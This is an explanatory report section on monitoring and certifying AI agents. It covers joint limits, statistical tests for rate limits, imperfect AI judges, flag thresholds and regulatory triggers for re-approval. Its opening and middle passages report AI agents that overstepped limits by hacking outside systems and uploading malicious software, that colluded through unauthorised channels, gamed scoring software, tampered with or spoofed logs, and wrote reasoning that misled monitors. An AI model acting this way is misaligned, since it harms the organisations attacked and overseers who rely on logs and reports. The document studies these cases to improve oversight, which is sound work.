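The agents in these experiments were simple, and most of the faults were artificial. In July 2026, a much larger group of real agents broke out of its limits during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main cause was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

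Investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on a shared message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each of which was supposed to work alone in a separate test environment. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's other main counts of more than 70,000 messages on the board and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

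The agents' joint behaviour was much more revealing than a typical agent's share of it. The agents averaged about 58 messages each. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, they had developed a general way to cheat on the hacking test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring software to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Someone examining one agent might have found a few odd messages and an attempt to cheat, but not a shared project involving hundreds of agents.

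The agents were supposed to be isolated, so the first message between them crossed the limit. Detecting this did not require a subtle statistical test or a baseline. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so there was no approved deployment to compare them with.

The channel was hard to monitor because it was not supposed to exist. A dependency map based on declared connections would have shown 1,200 separate points. A monitor would have had to look for unexpected traffic, or for many agents suddenly doing the same thing outside their tasks. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so the monitor would also have needed records the agents could not change.

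Hugging Face noticed the attack first. These are the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that later led to the attack emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| 7 July | Start of the week in which investigators counted about 1,200 agents using the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
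| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI conducted an internal investigation, then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials the agents had used and learned that they had already been revoked.

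The delay looks longer when measured from the first signs of trouble. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company found the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because some evidence was available and nobody acted on it in time.

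OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own claim, and those safeguards were not fully in use at the time. If it is right, the problem was where OpenAI applied its monitoring, and the easiest improvement would be to use the same safeguards during internal tests. OpenAI also plans to do more monitoring of the models' written reasoning and to create a central process for responding to incidents.

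The independent evidence covers a short period. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. The web version, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives a slightly longer range, starting on 26 June. Neither range includes May, so the account of events that month comes from OpenAI.

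### Limits on the joint outcome

A ban on messages between isolated agents is a limit on the group. In most groups the agents have to communicate, so they need other joint limits, such as a cap on the total effect of their actions. Stock exchanges have long used such limits, and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how they work and where they can fail.

That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell to about 9% below its previous close, much of it within a few minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. A joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how automated traders contributed. In an already nervous market, one large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless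 of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

Each program was following its own rules, so checking the programs one by one might not have revealed the danger. A limit on the market as a whole stopped the fall in futures. At 2:45 p.m., the exchange's software detected that further orders could cause an excessive price move and paused trading for five seconds, without having to identify who had caused the fall or why. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

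The pause covered only one market, and some individual shares kept falling. A few traded for as little as a cent. An existing rule would have halted the whole stock market after a 10% fall in the Dow, but the Dow did not fall quite that far. In June 2010, regulators added a five-minute pause in trading any large company's shares if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later lowered the first market-wide threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, a broader index. That rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

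The insurer could apply the same idea to emergency repairs. Suppose each of ten claims agents may book up to 20 repairs an hour, but the repair firms can handle only 120 in total. After a storm, each agent books 15. Every agent is within its own limit, but together they have promised 150 repairs, so 30 households will wait for repairs that the firms cannot carry out. A joint limit of 100 bookings an hour would pause the agents early enough for a person to find more repair firms or decide which homes are most urgent.

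A pause can also do harm, because water keeps running while the customer waits. The insurer should stop only the automatic bookings, pass new requests to staff and let the agents keep answering questions. The limit has to be low enough to give staff time to respond, but not so low that automatic bookings stop on every busy day.

To enforce a combined limit, someone also has to be able to see the total. An exchange can pause trading because every order in its market passes through its computers. The insurer can count its own agents' bookings, but if five other insurers use the same repair firms, combined bookings could exceed 120 while each insurer stays below 100. Only the repair firms or a shared booking platform could apply a limit to all the insurers.

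## Deciding that a limit was crossed

The insurer's joint cap of 100 repair bookings an hour is an *event limit*, which a single event can break. The 101st booking breaks it, and one line in a log proves the breach. The 0.5% limit on harmful answers is a *rate limit*, which depends on how often something happens across many events. The claims assistant already gave about eight harmful answers a day when it was approved, so no single one can break the limit.

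A reviewer checking a flag under an event limit has to determine whether the event happened and whether the limit forbade it. If the limit is on a rate, the reviewer has to estimate a rate that nobody can observe directly, then decide how much uncertainty to accept.

### When one event is enough

During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations in four incidents that Anthropic has since examined. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The organisations had not agreed to be attacked, so each break-in crossed a limit, whether or not the model believed it was in a simulation.

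Explaining the break-ins took longer. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic called them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. It later withdrew this explanation and admitted relying too heavily on what the models wrote. By then, its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the logs, editing the evidence to see whether the models would act differently.

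Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills, had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install packages. In the reruns, clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

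The new explanation changed the remedy, because a reckless model needs different training as well as a better-sealed test environment, but the models had still crossed a limit. A certifier can therefore record a crossing as soon as it is clear what happened, without waiting to establish the cause.

Written reasoning can also mislead an automatic monitor. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old logs, those that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the attack as a simulation. In fact, 15 real systems had installed the malicious package. For an event limit, a record of the agent's actions is therefore better evidence than its stated reasoning.

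Neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests knew about the open connection until extra monitoring revealed it in July. Anthropic concluded that watching the logs in real time would have helped expose it sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that now watches in real time for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person still has to judge what happened, and whether a blocked attempt crossed a limit depends on whether the limit forbids trying to gain access or only gaining it.

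### When only a rate can settle it

Suppose the insurer's experts score 5,000 randomly chosen answers and find 45 harmful ones, or 0.9%. Kaplan uses a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% as his example of a result that might or might not be a real change. A certifier instead has to determine whether the assistant's true rate is now above the 0.5% limit.

A *confidence interval* is the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* answers should contain about *np* harmful ones, with a standard deviation of √[*np*(1 − *p*)]. The 95% interval contains every rate whose expected count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed count. At a true rate of 0.5%, the expected count in 5,000 answers is 25 and the standard deviation is 5, so the observed count of 45 is four standard deviations above what is expected. The interval runs from about 0.67% to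 1.20%, which is entirely above the limit, so the certifier can conclude that the limit was crossed.

If the experts find 30 harmful answers instead, the interval runs from about 0.42% to 0.86%. The best estimate, 0.6%, is above the 0.5% limit, but an assistant exactly at the limit would produce 30 or more harmful answers in about one sample in five. The count is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has crossed its limit. It is fair evidence that the assistant has got worse, because 30 is more than two standard deviations above the 20 expected at the approved rate of 0.4%.

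The verdict on 30 depends on whether someone must show that the assistant is over the limit or that it is within it. The table gives a rule for each case, set so that an assistant exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of getting the wrong verdict.

| Harmful answers in 5,000 | Safe until shown otherwise | Unapproved until shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | Within the limit | Within the limit |
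| 17 to 33 | Treated as within the limit | Treated as over the limit |
| 34 or more | Over the limit | Over the limit |

### Who has to prove what

Insurers would probably prefer "safe until shown otherwise", because the assistant has already passed its approval tests and withdrawing it makes customers with burst pipes wait for a human. The stricter rule would also fail an unchanged assistant nearly four times in five, because at the approved rate of 0.4% it would produce 16 or fewer harmful answers in only about 22% of samples.

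But the approval tests measured the system as it was then, and a flag is a reason to doubt that it is still the same. The lenient rule also rewards an insurer for collecting little evidence. With only 500 scored answers, the experts would have to find six harmful ones, a rate of 1.2%, before anyone could declare a crossing. If an assistant's true rate were 1%, double the limit, the rule would miss the crossing about 62% of the time. Even with 5,000 answers, it would miss an assistant with a true rate of 0.6% about 75% of the time.

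"Unapproved until shown safe" puts the burden of doubt on the companies that can reduce it. They hold the logs, can pay for more scoring, and earn money while the system runs. Customers who get bad advice can't reduce the doubt themselves. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, took a similar position in a letter to Anthropic about its break-ins. The office complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and it had asked the company to rule out the possibility that a model could reason its way past its own correct conclusion.

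Developers sometimes accept this burden themselves, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The main reason was a British test in which its model attacked real targets, although Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating.

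The strict rule can demand more proof than anyone can supply, especially for rare failures. If a system fails at rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the *rule of three*, if *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.5% therefore requires 600 answers with no harmful ones, and showing that it is below one in a million requires three million. The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 90%, the bound rises to about 3.3/*n*.

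A system with a small but steady failure rate will rarely get through a long test without a failure. The approved assistant, which gives harmful answers 0.4% of the time, would get through 600 answers without a harmful one only 9% of the time. The insurer therefore has to score more answers and allow for some failures. To have an 80% chance of showing that an assistant with a 0.4% rate is below 0.5%, it needs about 29,000 answers, or two weeks of output.

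A certifier can use both rules at different stages. Before approval, the developer has to show that the system is within its limit. While the system runs, an ambiguous reading changes nothing, but after a serious flag the developer must show this again by a deadline or face a stated consequence. Under OpenAI's rule for urgent alerts, for example, staff have 30 minutes to show that a flag is false. The insurer would need at least two weeks, and it might have to stop answering motor questions if it missed the deadline. The certifier should fix the sample size and the deadline in advance so that the insurer can't keep sampling until it gets a favourable result.

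### Certification with an imperfect judge

At five minutes each, scoring 29,000 answers would take experts about 2,400 hours, so an insurer has a strong reason to use an AI judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to certify a failure rate this way without ignoring the judge's mistakes. Their test starts from the assumption that the rate is at or above the limit, so the developer has the burden of proof. It works as follows:

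1. People label a small random sample of answers, and the judge labels the same ones. The comparison gives *s*, the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f*, the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks.
2. The tester converts the limit *L* into an adjusted limit, the share of answers that the judge would mark if the system were exactly at its limit: *L*′ = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *L*.
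3. The judge labels a much larger sample of *N* answers.
4. The system passes only if the judge marks less than *L*′ minus a safety margin.

The margin, for a 5% chance of certifying a system that is exactly at its limit, is:

1.645 × √[*L*′(1 − *L*′)/*N* + *L*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*h* + (1 − *L*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*g*]

Here *h* and *g* are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the sample that people labelled. The three terms account for random variation in the large sample, uncertainty about *s* and uncertainty about *f*. Fewer human labels make the margin larger and the test harder to pass.

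The earlier judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones. It would mark 1.45% of the claims assistant's answers if 0.5% were harmful, which is the limit, and 1.36% if 0.4% were harmful, which is the approved rate. If people label 5,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful, and the judge labels a month's 60,000, the margin is 0.25 percentage points. The judge must therefore mark less than 1.19% of answers for the assistant to pass. At the approved rate, the assistant would usually fail, because the judge would mark about 1.36%. Its true rate of harmful answers would have to be about 0.22% for it to pass even half the time.

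The insurer would do better to ignore the judge and use only the 5,000 human labels, since the system can then pass with 16 harmful answers, or 0.32%. The judge's false positives cause the problem, because even with 5,000 labels the estimate of *f* is uncertain by about 0.14 points, more than the 0.09-point gap the test has to detect.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps. For this assistant, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers would have to wrongly mark fewer than about 0.27% of the harmless ones. The condition is easier to meet when failures are common. If the limit were 25% and the true rate 20%, a judge that wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers would clearly improve on human labels alone.

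In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and a chatbot's unsafe answers, Feng and colleagues found that their test kept the rate of wrongful certifications near the intended 5%. It certified more good systems than human labels alone did, provided the judge was accurate. A rival method, *prediction-powered inference*, usually certified even more good systems, but it gives the tester less information about the judge's errors. Feng and colleagues also warn that their formulas may be less precise for rare failures. A sample of 1,000 human labels from the claims assistant would contain about four harmful answers, too few to estimate *s*.

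The insurer could instead have experts read every answer the judge marks, which would remove the false positives. At the approved rate, that is about 814 answers a month, or 68 hours of work. Experts would still have to read a random sample of the unmarked answers to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

### The cost rule

No insurer can send every session to an expert, so someone has to choose how suspicious a session must be before the software flags it. Let *p* be the probability that the session contains a crossing, *F* the cost of a needless flag and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and staying silent costs *p* × *M*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

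*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a review costs $20 and an unnoticed crossing does $2,000 of damage that a review would have prevented. A miss has a net cost of $1,980, because skipping the review saves $20. The threshold for flagging a session is therefore a 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%, probability of a crossing, so staff should review a session even if it is 98% likely to be harmless.

A rough estimate of the damage is often good enough. If the damage is between $1,000 and $4,000, the threshold is between 0.5% and 2%. The cost of a needless flag is harder to estimate because it rises with the number of flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among programmers who had to approve each of an agent's commands and eventually stopped paying close attention. A needless flag can therefore cause a later miss, so *F* should include some of that damage.

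### Why most flags are wrong

A good detector can still produce mostly false flags if crossings are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a crossing, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions:

- 100 contain a crossing, and the detector flags 95 of them
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct. At $20 per review, the insurer needs at least 1% to be correct to break even, so it would lose money by reviewing them all.

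A second check on the flagged sessions can remove many of the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the real crossings and 2% of the harmless sessions, about 286 flags remain, and 30% of them are real crossings. However, the two checks together miss about 14 crossings, compared with five for the first check alone.

Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff in auto mode, the Claude Code feature that checks an agent's actions so users don't have to approve each one. gu-log (2026) reports the company's figures. On 10,000 real tool calls, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the share of misses rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate behind that 17% could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

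If one action in 10,000 is bad, the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms per million actions and adds about ten misses. Under the cost rule, this trade is worthwhile if a miss costs less than about 8,000 times as much as a false alarm. The ratio is only 99 for the insurer's $20 reviews, but it might well exceed 8,000 for an agent that could destroy a company's records.

After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic looked for others by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents, which involved seven test runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. The scan had therefore raised about 1.3 million alarms for each run that crossed a limit. No team of people could have read that many transcripts, so the result depends on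 how well Claude reviewed them.

An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because the search used to select transcripts with possible internet access had left out a whole set of them. A more sensitive detector would not have helped. A count of zero crossings is reliable only if the scan covers all the relevant transcripts.

According to ai.rud.is, software filters the alarms from routine monitoring of Anthropic's internal use and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers, which is a manageable workload. But some alarms never reached researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the filters and the recording of flagged traffic on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding its deliberate attack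 tests, it flagged 62, none of which showed worrying misuse.

Appeals against account bans give some idea of how often flags are wrong, though these flags concern users rather than an AI system's own behaviour. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The reversals amount to 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true error rate is uncertain, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and many wrongly banned users may never have appealed.

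### Matching the response to the flag

A flag strong enough to justify an expert's time may be too weak to justify taking a system offline. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that a single threshold cannot work for both decisions. If it is low, the software keeps stopping healthy agents, and each must pass a full set of tests before returning. If it is high, people learn of real changes late. Their scheme, described earlier, therefore begins with human review for all but the largest shifts.

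The cost rule gives the same result. Suppose a flag suggests that the claims assistant has broken its rate limit, and the experts need two days to check. Taking it offline during those two days costs $20,000 if the flag is wrong. If the flag is right, it prevents harm worth $5,000 more than the outage costs. The insurer should then take the assistant offline before the review only if a crossing is more than 80% likely:

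20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 5,000) = 80%

If two more days could do $380,000 of net damage, the threshold falls to 5%. Harm that nobody can undo, such as the leak of a medical file, belongs in this second group. By contrast, an insurer can usually reverse a wrongly rejected claim by paying it later.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a severity scale that Anthropic used to regrade Claude Code sessions its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. On this scale, 0 is a fully reversible action on the user's own files, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A reviewer could use such a scale to decide which flags to read first. It would be better to record severity and reversibility separately, because a recent backup can restore deleted rows but nothing can undo a leak.

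Another way to avoid needless flags is a *persistence rule*, which waits for an alarm to repeat before flagging. The control chart described earlier gives a false alarm about once every nine months. If a flag required alarms on two consecutive days, chance alone would cause one about once in 200 years. But after a rise to 0.9% harmful answers, the average delay would grow from 1.6 days to 4.2, and customers would get about 26 more harmful answers. For small rises, CUSUM is usually a better choice.

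Persistence rules do not suit event limits, because the first break-in already crosses the limit. They also fail when a harmless cause keeps recurring, such as a weekly batch of unusual claims that triggers the alarm every Monday and Tuesday.

Every flag also needs a review deadline. Without one, an insurer with a backlog could leave a flag unexamined for months while the assistant kept answering customers.

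## When a change ends an approval

A certifier may have to reconsider an approval even if nobody has found the system outside its safety limits. After a year, the claims assistant may have a newer model, rewritten instructions, thousands of stored conversations and a different mix of customers, so it may no longer be the system that the certifier approved. If no change ended the approval, the certificate would eventually describe a system that no longer exists, but ending it after every change would mean the insurer needed new tests to correct a spelling mistake.

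Regulators can approve a range of changes in advance, require a new assessment after a large change, or let an approval stand only while results remain good enough. The choice matters most for unplanned drift, because a rule that applies only when someone makes a change may never cover it.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell the device. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes such plans as authorising a limited range of modifications in advance. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

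An FDA discussion paper from 2019 illustrates the idea with software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms but still catch as many unstable patients. If a new version achieves this in the agreed tests, the maker can release it. If the new version can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new review before advertising that use, because the plan did not cover it.

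A plan for the claims assistant might look like this:

| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Replace the underlying model with a newer dated version from the same AI company |
| Test | Show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of answers are harmful |
| Comparison | Compare each new version with the approved one |
| If the test fails | Keep the old version |
| Not covered | Life insurance, new tools, or any change to the ban on promising payment |

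The choice of comparison prevents small losses from adding up. If the plan instead let each update raise the rate of harmful answers by 0.03 percentage points over the previous version, four updates could take it from 0.40% to 0.52%, which is over the limit.

Such a plan covers only changes that the maker decides to make, so drift that nobody caused would not trigger it. The plan also gives weak protection against side effects that its tests do not measure. For example, a plan with the same tests as OpenAI's release process would have allowed the sycophantic update of April 2025.

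### Changes that require a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment do not count, so the Act has its own version of a change control plan. These duties have not yet taken effect.

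It is unclear whether drift would count. The definition does not specify who must make the change, so it could arguably cover an agent whose accumulated memory has made it unsafe. But the definition does require a change to the system. In the earlier example of a growing share of motor customers, a provider could reasonably argue that only its customers had changed.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and adding a feature. The definition is partly circular, since a change is substantial if it calls for an assessment. Another definition in the text treats fine-tuning itself as a substantial modification, although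 fine-tuning changes the model rather than its deployment. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria. The main definition does not cover drift that occurs without a change in deployment.

A different clause could cover drift even when nobody has changed the model. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed certifier, which would report on them at least every six months. The certifier would also have to send a further report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid because of "new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes". However, the seven days start only once it makes that determination, so drift could go unreported for months if the certifier's monitoring is poor.

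The further report would not by itself take a model out of use. The developer would have seven days to tell the certifier how it plans to fix the problem, and the certifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan is adequate. If the certifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Unless the order provided otherwise, the suspension would also cover models made by modifying the suspended one, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning the model.

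### Approval that depends on results

The Ohio General Assembly bill makes verification depend on continued performance. A certifier would have to revoke a system's verification if the developer or deployer failed to do any of the following:

- meet the certifier's requirements
- cooperate with its ongoing monitoring
- follow its own AI policies and plans
- carry out corrective actions that the certifier prescribes

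The requirement to meet the certifier's standards could catch drift. If the certifier of the claims assistant required a rate of harmful answers below 0.5%, a rate of 0.6% would breach the requirement whatever the cause. The certifier would still need enough evidence to establish the rate. If the count were ambiguous, the outcome would again depend on who has the burden of proof, which the bill leaves to the certifier's plan.

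The table applies each approach to the claims assistant. For the EU column, it assumes that the assistant belongs to the high-risk class.

| Event | Change control plan | EU substantial modification | Ohio's continued results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company replaces the model under the same name | New review unless the plan allows it | New assessment if the change was unforeseen and affects compliance | Revocation if results miss the target or the insurer breaks a rule on giving notice |
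| The rate of harmful answers rises to 0.6% for no known reason | No trigger | Unclear | Revocation if the target is a requirement |
| More motor customers raise the rate to 0.55% | No trigger | Probably no trigger | Revocation if the target is a requirement |
| The rate drifts from 0.40% to 0.48% | No trigger | Probably no trigger | No trigger unless the certifier also limits drift |
| The insurer starts using the assistant for life insurance | New review | New assessment, because the purpose has changed | Depends on the certifier's requirements |

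Ohio's approach handles unexplained failures best, but the response can come late because it is triggered only when results miss a target. Change-based rules can trigger a test before customers are harmed. A certifier would do well to combine the two approaches by requiring new tests after listed changes and holding results to a target at all times.

### Reopening the approval of a group of agents

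Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing military and other systems. They argue that established methods assume test results stay informative until someone declares a change to the system. An agent with a lasting memory can break this assumption. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of activity at sea for successive watch officers. It passes on its inferences and real observations without marking which are which. The software version is the same, so current practice does not prompt a new test, even though the agent now works from information that was absent during testing.

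One solution is to keep a *frozen reference twin*, a copy of the agent with its approved model, settings and starting memory. Testers periodically give the twin a sample of the live agent's inputs and compare the results. Because both receive the same inputs, any difference between them can't be due to a change in users. The testers still need to run a null test on two copies of the twin to see how much identical agents differ by chance. The insurer could use this method only while the AI company kept the approved model available.

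Richard and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that a measured change in how agents in a group interact could reopen the group's accreditation, the formal permission to use it. The trigger could use indicators such as those in Rath's stability index, and the rule could let testers replace a poor indicator with a better one. A change in the group's membership or structure would also reopen the assessment, because agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Unlike Ohio's rule, the trigger based on interactions could respond to drift before results miss a target.

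The thresholds are the weak point. Rath's thresholds come from simulations, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated them for this use. They also cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the variation between runs. A trigger sensitive enough to detect such small effects would often go off when the group of agents had not changed. Suspending a planning system during a military operation could be dangerous, so for now a detected change is a better reason for a quick review than for automatic withdrawal of approval.

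### When the evidence no longer applies

The world can also change around an unchanged agent, so that its test results no longer describe the conditions it works in. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes reducing an agent's authority when this happens. In this scheme, a piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if:

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

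Here *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test result can still accurately record what testers found but no longer apply because conditions have changed.

Suppose tests showed that a trading agent was safe when prices moved moderately. A market crash breaks that assumption. The software then works as follows:

1. It identifies which test results depended on moderate price movements.
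2. It stops counting those results and withdraws the safety claims that relied on them.
3. It reduces the agent's authority, for example by lowering its trading limit or requiring a person to approve each trade.
4. It gives the reduced authority a new version number, so that a trade approved under version 41 but still waiting in a queue fails the check under version 42.

The agent can regain its authority if new evidence supports it. After a flood, staff might take over flood claims while the claims assistant continues to answer questions about car accidents. Restricting the approval this way is often better than revoking all of it, which would also end uses that still have good evidence.

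Shajari tested the scheme only with a simulated broker and one set of trading rules, and does not claim that it prevents harm in other fields. The scheme also needs someone to list the conditions each test depends on. If the assistant drifts in a way that no monitor detects, the old evidence will still appear to apply.

### What certifiers and developers could lose

A certifier that revokes an approval may lose a paying client, so the penalty for leaving a bad approval in place matters. In Ohio, a certifier could lose its licence over harm caused by a system it had verified, although the attorney general could first offer a chance to correct the problem if the public interest required it.

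A single harm can trigger this penalty, but the approval limits only the rate of harmful answers. At its approved rate, the claims assistant gives about 240 harmful answers a month. If one of them led a customer to leave a leak unrepaired and the house flooded, the certifier could lose its licence even though the assistant had stayed within the accepted limit. Certifiers would have a strong reason to be careful, but they might also refuse to verify useful systems that cannot avoid every harm.

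The federal bill gives certifiers a clearer reason to report failures. A certifier could lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It would keep the licence if it had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure was due to the developer not acting. Licensed certifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A certifier that was only careless could therefore lose its licence but would not have to compensate victims.

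Developers and deployers would gain legal protection under the Ohio bill. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable, provided a licensed certifier had verified the system for that risk at the time of the injury. To overcome the presumption, the person suing would need clear and convincing evidence of two things:

- The defendant had done something on a list that includes reckless misconduct, misleading the certifier, hiding a newly identified risk and ignoring a prescribed correction.
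- That conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a sufficiently direct one.

Suppose the claims assistant drifts over its limit in February, its wrong advice leads to water damage in March, and the certifier revokes the verification in April. The presumption still applies to the March damage. The customer has a way to overcome the presumption if the insurer knew about the drift in February and didn't disclose it, but may have no misconduct to prove if nobody noticed the drift.

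The bill therefore gives an insurer some reason not to monitor too closely. The duty to cooperate with the certifier's monitoring limits this incentive, because an insurer that refused would lose its verification. The protection would work better if it also depended on the insurer keeping an agreed monitor running and passing on its flags.

### California's voluntary certifiers

California has enacted a law that creates a status for certifiers but leaves out most of these powers. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating certifiers and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law does not require anyone to hire a certifier, and a designation does not mean the state endorses the systems the certifier examines.

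CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one earlier draft of the law would have made certification a defence to liability, and a later one would have created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Certifiers would also have had to decertify models that no longer met their requirements. The signed law contains none of these provisions. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

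The definition of an audit also changed. An earlier draft covered audits of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety or reliability. The final law covers audits of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. This kind of audit might not reveal drift, because an insurer could have a sound complaints procedure and an assistant that has drifted over its limit.

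The three American texts differ in their legal force as well as their content.

| Text | Status | Must developers hire a certifier? | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio H.B. 628 | Bill, as introduced in the 2025–2026 session | No | Presumption against liability for verified systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in a 22 July 2026 text with blanks for its number and committee | Yes, for the largest developers | Certifiers immune except for wilful misconduct |
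| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | No | An audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |

Without the presumption that earlier drafts included, California developers have less reason to hire a certifier. But an outdated certificate would give them less protection in court than it could under the Ohio bill.

### What a certifier needs to see

A certifier cannot tell whether a system has changed if it sees only what an ordinary customer sees.

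| The certifier needs | Reason | An ordinary API account usually provides |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, dated version name | To know which system produced each result | Sometimes a dated version, sometimes a name under which the model can change |
| Notice of changes | To know when to test again | Release notes, at the supplier's discretion |
| Logs of actions, settings and memory | To find out why behaviour changed | The customer's own requests and answers |
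| Tests with reasoning switched off | To find changes that reasoning hides | This option for some models only |
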